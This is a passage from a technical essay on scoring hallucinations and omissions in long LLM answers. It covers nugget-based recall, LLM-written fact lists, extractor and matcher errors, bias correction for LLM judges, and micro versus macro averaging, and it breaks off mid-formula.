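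Facts that the document supports but the question didn't ask for also need a rule. Suppose another clause of the lease does promise the refund within 14 days. If the grader counts the wrong fee once, the lease answer's consistency rate is 2/5 with the refund labeled as hallucinated, 2/4 with it left out of the count, and 3/5 with it labeled as consistent. Leaving it out seems best for most purposes, because the model didn't invent the refund but giving credit for it would reward padding. This rule requires the grader to check every answer fact that matches no gold fact against the full document.

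When several passages establish the same fact, Yuan and colleagues recommend marking all of them and accepting any one. These passages are hard to find. Searching for the same number or phrase produces many false matches, because a figure such as 41% can refer to several unrelated things in one report. The two open models they tried as judges missed 13 and 24 of the 49 known cases in which text repeats an image or an image repeats text. Checking which passages the systems cited in their answers can help narrow the search. On MMDocRAG, 30% of the unmarked candidates that at least half of the systems had cited were valid evidence, compared with 0.4% of those that fewer than a quarter had cited.

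## Which omissions count, and how much

Fact recall is harder to measure than the lease clause suggests. The clause has four terms, the tenant needs all four, and few people would dispute that list. A question like "What is AARP?" has no comparable list of required facts. Hundreds of true facts about AARP, an American membership organization for people over 50, could go into an answer, so someone has to decide which ones it must include.

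### Vital and okay facts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) faced this problem in 2003, when it added questions such as "Who is Vlad the Impaler?" to the question-answering test at its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes the pilot, in which six research contractors submitted eight sets of answers to 25 questions. For each question, an assessor read all the answers and listed the relevant "nuggets", meaning facts that an assessor could judge present or absent in an answer. The assessor then marked a nugget as vital if a good definition had to include it. The others, which later papers call "okay", are welcome but optional.

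For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the assessor marked Reeve's acting, accident, and treatment as vital nuggets. His autobiography and his campaigning on spinal cord injuries were only "okay", so an answer could omit them without losing recall. Another assessor might well have marked the campaigning as vital.

Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, set out the official formulas. Length is in characters, not counting spaces.

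- recall = vital nuggets in the answer / vital nuggets on the list
- allowance = 100 × the number of vital and okay nuggets in the answer
- precision = 1 if the answer is no longer than the allowance, and otherwise 1 − (length − allowance) / length, which simplifies to allowance / length
- F-beta = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The number β sets how much more recall matters than precision, and β = 1 gives ordinary F1. TREC used β = 5 in 2003 and β = 3 in 2004 and 2005. Voorhees acknowledged that 5 was arbitrary.

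For example, an 800-character answer that contains three of six vital nuggets and two okay ones has a recall of 3/6, or 0.50. Its five nuggets give it an allowance of 500 characters, so its precision is 500/800, or 0.625. F is 0.50 with β = 5, 0.51 with β = 3 and 0.56 with β = 1.

With β = 5, cutting the 300 surplus characters would raise F only from 0.504 to 0.510. Replacing some of them with a fourth vital nugget would raise it to 0.67. Developers would therefore improve a system's score much more by looking for more facts than by shortening the answer.

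Length is a strange substitute for precision, but Voorhees used it because the assessors couldn't count the facts in an answer. They generally agreed on what a definition should contain and could find those facts in the answers. But one answer mentioned that Reeve would star on Sunday in ABC's remake of *Rear Window*, and nobody could say how many facts that was. We can't calculate precision without the total number of facts in an answer, and recall alone would reward padding.

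The substitute penalizes a false statement only for its length, which is a serious flaw when measuring hallucinations. Adding a false sentence of 50 characters to the answer above lowers F from 0.504 to 0.503 with β = 5, and F would not change at all if the answer had enough unused allowance. The invented deposit refund in the lease answer would have hardly lowered its score. An answer that gets a vital nugget wrong loses the credit for that nugget, but so does an answer that leaves it out.

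Two assessors judged every answer in the pilot, each with their own list of nuggets. Their rankings of the eight systems differed only in the order of two that were nearly tied. The scores changed more, with the second assessor's averages 0.04 to 0.11 higher. Changing the assessor can therefore shift the scores without changing the ranking, at least when the systems are far apart. In the full 2003 test, the systems were often closer together. Voorhees reports in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* that with 50 questions, two systems had to differ by 0.1 for 95% confidence that the difference was real, and relatively few did.

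### Weighting facts by votes

A strict division into vital and okay can also produce absurd scores. For a 2005 question about the F16 fighter jet, the only vital nugget was that the first F16s were built in 1974. An answer that described the aircraft in detail but omitted this fact would score zero. Lin and Demner-Fushman found that the median score was zero on 22 of the 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005, so scores on those questions could hardly distinguish a mediocre system from a useless one.

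Their remedy was to ask more people. Nine new assessors labeled the existing nuggets as vital or okay, which gave ten opinions on each. A nugget's weight is the number of people who called it vital, divided by the highest such number for that question. Recall then becomes:

weighted recall = total weight of the nuggets in the answer / total weight of all nuggets on the list

The number of questions with a median of zero fell to 17, 23 and 27 in the three years. System rankings based on the weights agreed better with each assessor's own ranking than the official rankings did. Some of that gain was automatic, because each assessor's votes were part of the weights. Most of the gain came from adding a second assessor. Assessors are expensive, but adding more than two made no significant difference to the rankings.

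Votes measure how many people think a fact is important, so they can give too little weight to a technical condition that most people overlook. If ten people labeled the lease terms, all ten might call the fee, the notice period and the earliest date vital, while only four said the same of registered mail. The weights would be 1, 1, 1 and 0.4, and an answer that omitted registered mail would have a recall of 3/3.4, or 0.88, instead of the 0.75 it would have with equal weights. But the landlord can still reject a notice that wasn't sent by registered mail, so a tenant who doesn't know about that condition needs the answer to include it.

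### When a model writes the list

Two decades later, TREC revived nuggets for systems that search a collection for passages and then write an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The 2024 RAG track had 301 queries from the logs of the Bing search engine, 113 million passages and a limit of 400 words per answer. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe its scoring tool, AutoNuggetizer, which gives GPT-4o the assessor's work:

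1. The model goes through the relevant passages and keeps updating a list of at most 30 nuggets, each no longer than 12 words.
2. It labels each nugget vital or okay, and the tool keeps the 20 most important.
3. It compares the list with each answer and marks every nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported.

The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. Partial support earns nothing, and okay nuggets don't count. The length penalty has been dropped, so only the word limit restricts padding. In an earlier report, *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024) state that they don't consider hallucinations, because the track assesses citations separately. A system that hasn't reached the word limit can therefore add guesses without lowering this score.

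NIST assessors checked the tool on 56 queries and 45 sets of answers. For 36 queries, they edited a list of nuggets the model had drafted, which took about an hour per query. For the other 20, they wrote the list themselves, which took about two and a half hours. They then matched the nuggets to the answers by hand. Pradeep and colleagues compared the resulting rankings of systems with the automatic ones using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

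The tau was 0.89 where people edited the model's list and 0.73 where they wrote their own. The lists people wrote themselves covered fewer queries, which explains part of the gap, since a sample of only 20 edited lists gave 0.83. The rest may come from assessors staying close to the model's draft. If so, 0.89 overstates how well the model's lists match what people would include in a complete answer.

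Agreement was much weaker on single queries. In the comparison with edited lists, the average tau per query was 0.49. It rose to 0.66 when the model used the edited list and did only the matching, so a good part of the disagreement was about which facts an answer needed. The tool can rank systems over many queries, but it is unreliable for identifying what is missing from one answer.

On the 20 queries for which people wrote their own lists, the model also marked more nuggets as vital, about 13 per query compared with about 8 for people. One query in the track was about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. The automatic list included, as vital, that the rulers waged wars to capture more slaves. The edited list had a similar nugget, that they sold war captives to European traders, but the assessor marked it as only okay, not vital. The sample answer contained neither nugget,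 which counted against it on the automatic list but not on the edited one.

### A target number instead of a list

It is possible to avoid writing a list by deciding only how many facts a good answer should have. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, did this for LongFact, a set of thousands of open-ended questions on 38 topics that GPT-4 generated. If an answer has S supported facts and the target is K, then:

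recall = min(S/K, 1)

This is cheap, and it works for questions with no natural limit, such as a request for everything notable about a city.

However, recall does not depend on which facts the answer contains. With K = 4, an answer that gives the notice period, the earliest date and two true facts about pets and parking has a recall of 4/4, even though it omits the fee and registered mail. The choice of K is also questionable. As Jafari and colleagues explain, Wei and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that a group of models produced. If newer models made twice as many claims, K would rise from 4 to 8, and the recall of an answer with exactly the four terms the tenant needs would drop to 0.5. Jafari and colleagues call such targets brittle because the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants.

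### Rating each fact for importance

Jafari and colleagues return to a list, but let a model create it and weigh every fact on it. Their method retrieves documents for the question, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the question) and for salience (how central it is to the topic). Subtracting 1 from each rating and dividing by 4 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The importance of a fact is a weighted sum of the two:

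importance = α × scaled relevance + β × scaled salience

Here β is a weight, unrelated to the β in F-beta. The main version sets both weights to 1. Recall is then the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list.

Invented ratings for the lease show the effect:

| Term | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
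| Length of notice | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| Earliest date | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
| Registered mail | 4 | 3 | 1.25 |

The total importance is 7. An answer that omits registered mail has a weighted recall of 5.75/7, or 0.82, while one that omits the fee has 5/7, or 0.71. Unweighted recall would be 0.75 for both. A fact with the lowest rating on both scales has an importance of zero, so omitting irrelevant material in the documents doesn't lower an answer's weighted recall.

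The salience and relevance ratings overlap. The instructions to the model define salience as how important a sentence is for answering the question, compared with the other sentences on the list. That is close to relevance, so adding the two ratings may largely count the same judgment twice.

The study tested six models, all now old, on 183 biographies, 200 LongFact questions and 200 prompts from LongForm, a collection built from existing web documents. Its abstract concludes that current models do substantially better on precision than on recall. The results with all facts weighted equally support that for biographies and LongForm, where precision was higher for every model. LongFact is different:

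| Model | Precision on LongFact (%) | Recall on LongFact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.5 | 34.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.5 | 37.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.6 | 42.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.6 | 44.4 |

Three of the six models had higher recall than precision, and Gemini's recall was almost 16 points higher than its precision. Gemini also wrote by far the most, with about eight claims for every fact on the list. GPT-4o mini had the highest precision and nearly the same recall as Gemini with about five claims per fact, so a model didn't have to write at great length to cover the facts.

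Comparing the levels of precision and recall may not mean much here. Precision depends on how much evidence the search finds, and recall depends on how many facts the method puts on the list. Adding ten minor facts to the list would lower recall without changing precision. Such effects can be large. On biographies, GPT-4o mini had a precision of only 13.3%, whereas ChatGPT had scored 58.3% on the same 183 people in the earlier FActScore study. The retrieved passages probably supported only a small part of what GPT-4o mini wrote, since most of its failed claims were unsupported rather than contradicted, and a newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at biographies.

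Jafari and colleagues recomputed recall using only the most important fact on each list, then the top five, then all of them. Models covered the few most important facts fairly well but were less reliable on the full set. An answer that has the essentials but lacks the details can therefore get a low unweighted recall, even though it would serve many users well.

### Lists, options and order

All of these scores treat the required facts as separate items. That works for the lease, where the tenant needs every term. It doesn't work for a question about which dishes use a certain ingredient, because a good answer names several and no particular dish is essential. It also doesn't work for a process, where an answer can give every step correctly but in the wrong order.

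GAMUT, Chen and colleagues' test of questions about photographs, handles these cases by describing a complete answer in two stages. A structured version first labels each item as a single fact, a list that must be complete, a list of options, an ordered process or a relationship. Fixed rules then turn this version into a checklist that a model can grade one line at a time. If there are seven acceptable dishes, the checklist has one important check for naming at least two of them and a less important check for each dish. The first check sets a target number, as the formula from Wei and colleagues does, but only facts from the approved list count towards it. By this method, 98% of the 1,813 questions needed more than single facts.

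Each check belongs to one of three tiers. Facts that a correct answer must contain carry 60% of the score, valuable additions 30% and background 10%, so an answer with all the essentials and nothing else scores 0.6. Within a tier, let M be the number of checks that the answer meets, P the number it partly meets, S the number it misses and C the number it contradicts. The score is:

(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

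A contradiction lowers the score more than an omission because it reduces the numerator and increases the denominator. If all four lease terms are essential and the answer omits registered mail, the score is 3/4 with the right fee, 2/4 with no fee, and (2 − 2) / (2 + 1 + 2) = 0 with the wrong fee. The invented deposit refund doesn't affect the score because no check mentions deposits. GAMUT therefore penalizes errors about the facts on its checklist, but it would need a separate precision check to catch inventions about anything else.

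Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score, 58.7%. It scored 63.9% on essential facts, 51.9% on valuable facts and 45.1% on background, which fits the finding that models cover important facts best. It lost some points because it failed to recognize what was in the photograph. When Chen and colleagues rewrote the questions to name the subject, its score rose to 73.7%, which is the better guide to how well it answers from text.

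Chen and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 grade all the answers, and it produced the same ranking as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is good evidence that the grader didn't favor its own answers. The checklists could still favor Gemini models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted both the questions and the checklists. People revised them in several rounds, but a model may be more likely to mention facts that it would itself put on a list. Gemini models took three of the top four places with photographs and the top three without them. They may be better at this task, but changing the grader can't show that, because every grader used the same checklists. Having another company's model draft some of the checklists would be a better test.

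### Is an omission as bad as a hallucination?

GAMUT's penalty of 2 was chosen rather than measured, but *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on what the penalty might be. In the study, GPT-4 wrote medical notes from transcripts of mock consultations with a family doctor, using 25 transcripts in each of 18 experiments. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript for hallucinations, and every sentence of the transcript against the note for relevant omissions. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

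| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Share of errors that were major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm. This is true per error, since a hallucination was 2.6 times as likely to be major. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A hospital that checked these notes only for hallucinations would miss most of the errors that could affect a patient.

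The two percentages in the "Errors" row aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of note sentences and the other is a share of transcript sentences. Transcripts contain greetings and small talk that no note should include, so the share of relevant sentences omitted from the notes must be higher than 3.45%.

The three-to-one ratio also depends on the model's instructions. Two of the 18 experiments produced 108 of the 286 major omissions. Of the two best experiments, each with 25 notes, one had one major hallucination and ten major omissions, and the other had two major hallucinations and no major omissions. The study used a single model from 2023, and all the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first prompts. The figure of 2.6 is therefore a rough estimate for one kind of document.

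Hallucinations and omissions can also both be minor. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examines GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries of 100 hospital visits. Both kinds of error occurred, but the average error had little potential for harm. A simple count would weight the many trivial errors in such summaries the same as the few dangerous ones.

### Equal weights, weights by harm or two rates

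A team that has counted both kinds of error can report them in three ways. The table shows all three for three versions of the lease answer, with the wrong fee counted once, as a hallucination. The middle column weights hallucinations by 2.6, the figure from the medical notes, using C / (C + 2.6H + O), where C, H and O are the numbers of consistent, hallucinated and omitted facts.

| Answer | Equal weights | Hallucinations weighted 2.6 | Two rates |
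|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer, with the wrong fee and the invented refund | 40% | 24% | 2 of 4 stated facts hallucinated, 1 of 4 gold facts omitted |
| Same answer with no fee | 40% | 30% | 1 of 3 hallucinated, 2 of 4 omitted |
| Three correct terms, without registered mail | 75% | 75% | 0 of 3 hallucinated, 1 of 4 omitted |

Equal weights give the ordinary consistency rate. Their main advantage is that nobody has to justify a weight like 2.6, and two teams using the same facts will get the same result. They are reasonable when the list contains only vital facts and an omission would harm the reader about as much as an error. But they give the first two answers the same score, although the false fee is worse for the tenant.

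Weights by harm do separate them. They suit a team that knows how people will use the answers and has evidence of the harm that wrong or incomplete answers cause. Borrowing a weight from another setting is risky. A weight based on medical notes is a poor guide to leases, and even within one lease the type of error is a poor guide to how much harm it does. The false fee leaves the tenant one month's rent short. Leaving out registered mail can invalidate the notice and start another 90 days, which may mean about three months' more rent. The omission is worse here, so a rule that counts every hallucination 2.6 times as much as an omission ranks the two errors in the wrong order. It would be better to weight each fact by what happens when the reader lacks it or gets it wrong. That takes more work, but graders who already rate facts as vital or okay could rate the harm at the same time.

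Reporting hallucination and omission rates separately lets readers decide how much weight to give each. This is enough to compare two systems when one is better on both rates, because no choice of weights could reverse the result. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, having several AI agents work together cut the hallucination rate from 33.6% to 20.6% and the omission rate from 38.5% to 24.5%.

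When one system hallucinates less and another omits less, it helps to work out how much worse a hallucination would have to be than an omission to change the choice between them. Of the two best experiments with medical notes, the one with fewer major hallucinations is preferable only if a major hallucination is more than ten times as harmful as a major omission. Few doctors would probably consider hallucinations that much worse, so the choice is fairly easy, although 25 notes is a small sample.

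The same calculation applies to GAMUT, where Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted fewer facts than Gemini 3.1 Pro but omitted more. Based on each model's overall shares of checks met, missed and contradicted, and ignoring the tiers, Claude would overtake Gemini if the penalty for a contradiction were raised from 2 to more than about 4.6. That penalty would be too high for a question about how to cook a dish, but it could be reasonable for one about a drug dose.

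## How far extraction and matching can be trusted

The scores in the lease example assume that the extractor finds every fact and the matcher judges each one correctly, but in practice both make mistakes. The table below starts from the original lease answer and adds one mistake at a time. The matcher compares two lists of facts, and the wrong fee counts as both a hallucination and an omission.

| Mistake | Precision | Recall | F1 |
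|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/4 | 2/4 | 0.50 |
| Extractor misses the invented refund in the answer | 2/3 | 2/4 | 0.57 |
| Extractor misses the notice period in the answer | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.29 |
| Extractor misses registered mail in the lease | 2/4 | 2/3 | 0.57 |
| Extractor splits the invented refund into two facts | 2/5 | 2/4 | 0.44 |
| Matcher accepts one month's rent as two months' | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
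| Matcher rejects the correct notice period | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.25 |

The answer is the same in every row, but its F1 ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. The matcher's mistakes distort the score most because each affects both lists. A wrong rejection adds a false hallucination and a false omission, and a wrong acceptance hides a real one of each. When the extractor misses the notice period, it also creates a false omission, though a matcher that read the answer's full text would avoid this.

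Splitting a claim can raise or lower the score. The refund claim splits into "the landlord refunds the deposit" and "the refund comes within 14 days". The clause supports neither, so this split lowers precision. The incorrect fee claim could split into "the tenant must pay a fee", which is true, and "the fee is one month's rent", which is false. That split alone would raise precision to 3/5.

### What extractors miss

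Extractors rarely invent facts. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. Only one misstated the response, and 13 others made no sense without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026) covers long answers to veterinary questions and reports problems in 11 of 120 segments. Most were minor, such as a slight change of meaning, and none was an invented fact.

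Missing facts are a bigger problem, and checking the extracted list can't reveal them. In *VERIFASTSCORE*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to extract and verify claims in one pass, because the older VeriScore method needed about 60 calls to models and search engines for each response. Rajendhran then checked 401 of the new model's claims, from 21 responses. All of them came from the response, but the model had missed claims in about 29% of the responses. In half of those cases, only about three responses, it had taken claims only from the last few sentences, so the precision scores don't measure the accuracy of the earlier ones. About 10% of the extracted claims were also impossible to verify, because the response had left out a detail such as a name or date.

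Long source documents are harder to extract facts from. In *FACTEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024), four models split 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems into facts. For discharge summaries, o1-mini produced 1.55 facts per sentence and Llama 3 8B only 0.60, a 2.6-fold difference. For nursing notes, the range was narrower, from 1.58 to 2.42. These models are old, and the weakest was much worse than the others. But even GPT-4o, whose facts were all correct in an expert review of 20 notes, produced a complete list for only one of them. Some lists for long notes had more than 200 facts and still left out content. A gold list that a model extracts from a long document is therefore likely to have gaps, which can make recall too high.

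Extraction errors can also look like hallucinations. In one of Rajendhran and colleagues' examples, a response explained that crossing a rainforest is hard partly because its unpredictable weather can bring sudden rainstorms. VeriScore extracted a claim the response had not made, "Navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms", and correctly marked it unsupported.

### How finely to split

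*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares three extraction methods on the same 200 long answers. The methods extracted 5,198, 10,686 and 10,032 facts. The last figure is for the paper's own method, which attaches conditions such as dates and places to a fact as "qualifiers". Counting each qualifier separately raises its total to 15,216.

A factual consistency score depends on how a sentence is divided into facts. For example, if only the year is wrong in "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments," the score is 0/1 when the sentence counts as one fact and 2/3 when the population, the year and the exclusion count separately.

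They then compared automatic scores with human ones on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. With their largest Qwen model, the average error was 8.2 percentage points when they counted qualifiers separately and removed duplicates, 8.5 points when they kept the duplicates, and 9.2 points when they scored each claim as a whole. The order was the same with all five models they tried. The correlation with the human scores stayed between 0.88 and 0.89, so the choice of unit affected the level of the scores much more than the ranking. The human scores also came from counting small facts, which favors a method that does the same.

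Splitting claims doesn't always make matching more accurate. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that it helped an 8-billion-parameter matcher on five sets of claims, by 0.2 points on claims that were already simple and by 25.8 points on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger found no such gain on SciFact with a 397-billion-parameter model, which scored 89.0 on whole claims and 87.2 on claims split with their method. Their sample had only 89 SciFact claims, but their overall results also slightly favored whole claims. This is probably because a strong matcher can already handle several parts of a claim at once, so splitting mostly adds chances for error.

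However, these tests gave one verdict per claim, and a consistency rate requires counting separate facts. Checking a claim as a whole can also miss errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a model that accepted claims with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. In the lease answer, such a model could accept a wrong fee because the notice period in the same claim was correct.

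*The Warrant Gap* (2026) found that splitting every claim into the same six parts (who, what, when, where, why and how) broke short claims into fragments too vague to check. Splitting each claim into as many facts as it contained avoided this.

### Lenient and strict matchers

In the hand check of VeriFastScore, 8.5% of the verdicts were wrong. Of these errors, 76% were unsupported claims that the model had accepted, often because the evidence covered the same topic or a similar entity at a different time or place. Out of every 100 claims, the model wrongly accepted about 6.5 and wrongly rejected about 2, which would make precision roughly 4 points too high. Munnangi and colleagues found that GPT-4o was similarly lenient. It recognized 96% of the pairs that clinical experts considered entailed, but 14% of the pairs it accepted were not entailed according to the experts.

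Strict matching can greatly understate agreement. Rajendhran and colleagues also measured how often their model produced the same claims and verdicts as VeriScore. Agreement was 23.7% when the wording had to be identical and 71.6% when GPT-4o-mini judged whether two claims meant the same thing, so most of the disagreement under strict matching came from paraphrase.

Hand checks like these are slow. A faster test is to damage correct answers by known amounts and see whether the score falls. *GO FIGURE* (2020) applied this idea to measures for grading summaries. *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?", Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to answers to 100 questions. A language model paraphrased each correct answer, then changed more of its facts in each of four steps. In an answer about US independence, July 4, 1776 first became August 5, 1776, and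 in the last version the colonies were escaping Spanish rule.

A score that tracked the damage perfectly would have a correlation of −1 with it. Six models that graded the answers directly had correlations between −0.62 and −0.74. RAGAS, a tool that splits the answer and the reference into claims and calculates F1, reached −0.87. It used GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the six, so Llama 3.3 70B provides a fairer comparison. Its correlation was −0.74 when it graded answers directly and −0.83 when it only split them into claims and a separate entailment model did the matching. This is good evidence for scoring fact by fact.

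However, the test changed facts but never deleted them, so it doesn't show whether a metric detects omissions. A team could test this by deleting the mention of registered mail from a complete lease answer and checking that only recall falls.

A good metric should also ignore changes that don't affect the facts. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad, 2024) found that some metrics for summaries reacted more to harmless edits than to corrected errors. Most of the tested metrics gave a summary a higher score when it gained sentences with no real content. A fact score could have the same weakness. Adding "The lease sets out the terms of the tenancy" to the lease answer would give the extractor another supported fact and raise precision from 2/4 to 3/5.

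The most robust metric in that study was a ChatGPT prompt, but according to the version published in 2025, it probably relied more on the model's existing knowledge than on the source. That would be a serious fault in document question answering, because a matcher trained on many leases with a fee of one month's rent might accept the false fee.

A matcher can be useless and still have high overall accuracy. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several metrics with human labels in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* and found that GPT-4 agreed with people best on average. Two other metrics also seemed to do well on two sets of chatbot replies, but only because they labeled every reply a hallucination and most of the replies were. To catch this, a team has to measure a matcher's accuracy separately on consistent and inconsistent facts.

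### What a biased matcher does to the score

Let p be the true share of an answer's facts that are consistent, s the share of consistent facts that the matcher passes, and t the share of inconsistent facts that it catches. The matcher passes s × p correctly and (1 − t) × (1 − p) by mistake, so:

observed rate = s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)

This is the same as:

observed rate = (1 − t) + (s + t − 1) × p

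With s = 0.95 and t = 0.80, the observed rate is 0.20 + 0.75p.

| True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 87.5% |
| 98% | 93.5% |
| 100% | 95% |

Matcher errors make poor systems score too high and good ones too low. Two systems with true rates of 90% and 98% score 87.5% and 93.5%, so a gap of 8 points shrinks to 6. Every gap is multiplied by the same factor, s + t − 1, which is 0.75 here, so all systems would get the same score if s + t were 1.

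These values of s and t are realistic. If VeriFastScore accepted 59% of the claims, the share VeriScore accepted in the larger dataset, its error figures give an s of about 0.96 and a t of about 0.86.

Solving the equation for p gives a correction:

p = (observed rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that act as judges. To use it, a team needs people to label some of the facts that the matcher has judged. Suppose the matcher passed 95 of the 100 facts they labeled consistent and rejected 80 of the 100 they labeled inconsistent. The formula then corrects an observed pass rate of 87.5% to (0.875 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 90%.

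The estimates of s and t are uncertain because they come from a sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the resulting error. In this example, the corrected 90% has a margin of about 5.2 points either way, no matter how many other facts the matcher judges. Most of that margin comes from uncertainty about s, because most of the system's facts are consistent. The paper's rule for dividing the labels would use about 156 consistent facts and 44 inconsistent ones, which would cut the margin to 4.4 points.

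But if people labeled 200 randomly chosen facts from the system and ignored the matcher, the margin would be 4.2 points. So the correction does not improve precision for a single system here. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they tested seven judge models on comparisons of chatbot replies. With every judge, using the human labels alone would have been more precise.

Reusing s and t for other systems avoids the need for new labels. The share of errors can differ between the labeled sample and the new system's answers, but s and t must be the same for both.

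### When the correction fails

Suppose a second system also has a true rate of 90%, but it writes long, hedged sentences, and the matcher passes only 88% of its consistent facts. Its observed rate is 81.2%, 6.3 points below the first system's. Correcting both scores with the first system's s and t gives 90% for the first system and 81.6% for the second. The correction widens the gap to 8.4 points, even though their true rates are equal.

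*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts as judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same s and t put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. That interval looks like strong evidence that Qwen is more accurate, which is wrong. The judge's s + t − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

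Using separate values of s and t for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels for each model and gives the judge's verdicts less weight when the judge is poor. It put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, about three times the true gap. Neither method made the comparison reliable with a judge this poor.

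The matcher's error rates can also differ between hallucinations and omissions. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) tested language models as judges of mental-health chatbot replies. GPT-5 caught 15% of the replies with hallucinations and 72% of those with omissions, while GPT-4o-mini caught 9% and 67%. The higher figures for omissions came partly from flagging too many replies, since only 24% of those GPT-5 flagged for omissions had one. These judges had no document to check against, so a matcher that can check the lease should do better, but the gap shows why each type of failure needs its own s and t.

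Mixing up the rates for hallucinations and omissions can cause a large error. Suppose 10% of a system's facts are hallucinated, and the matcher passes every consistent fact but catches only 15% of the hallucinated ones. The observed hallucination rate is then 1.5%. Dividing by 0.15 recovers the true 10%, but dividing by 0.72, the rate for omissions, gives about 2%. Even among hallucinations, a matcher may catch more unsupported facts than contradicted ones, so t can change when a system starts making a different kind of error.

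The human labels have limits too. After Hussain and colleagues removed the weakest annotators, the remaining 55 had an average F1 of only 0.54 against the agreed labels. Judging whether a lease requires 90 days' notice is much easier than judging a reply to someone in distress, but the formula treats human labels as correct in both cases.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, describes two more limits. In one batch, the judge reported no failures, and the formula could not show how many the judge had missed. The formula could correct the scores for other batches only very roughly, because the study measured how many types of failure the judge caught, while the score counted conversation turns. For the same reason, an error rate measured on whole answers can't correct a score based on single facts.

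Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates for each system, with intervals, and making weaker claims when s + t − 1 is low or differs between systems. This requires labeling some facts from every system, which reduces the saving that made the correction attractive.

None of this corrects for facts the extractor misses. If it skips the invented refund, the refund will not appear in any sample of extracted facts. To catch such omissions, someone has to read a few answers in full, along with the gold evidence, and list the facts by hand. For VeriFastScore, 21 responses were enough to show that the model sometimes extracted facts only from the end of a response.

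## How to average over questions with different numbers of facts

A fact score for one answer is a fraction, such as 2/4 for the precision of the original lease answer. Scoring a test with hundreds of questions means combining these fractions into one number. This would be easy if every question had the same number of facts, but the number varies. In DocScope, the test by Feng and colleagues, questions have about five facts on average and a maximum of 64.

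The *micro-average* pools the facts of all questions and computes one rate, so every fact weighs the same. The *macro-average* computes a rate for each question and takes the mean, so every question weighs the same. Suppose a model answers three questions about a lease:

| Question | Scored facts | Consistent facts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are all the tenant's duties? | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| What happens if the rent is late? | 5 | 3 | 60% |
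| Who pays for boiler repairs, and by when? | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The micro-average is 21/27, or 77.8%. The macro-average is (90% + 60% + 0%) / 3, or 50%. Both are correct, but each alone would give a reader a very different idea of the model.

The gap has an exact formula. Let n be the number of scored facts in a question and p the rate for that question, so the question has n × p consistent facts. Then:

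- micro = mean(n × p) / mean(n)
- macro = mean(p)

The covariance of n and p, which is positive when the two tend to rise together, is:

Cov(n, p) = mean(n × p) − mean(n) × mean(p)

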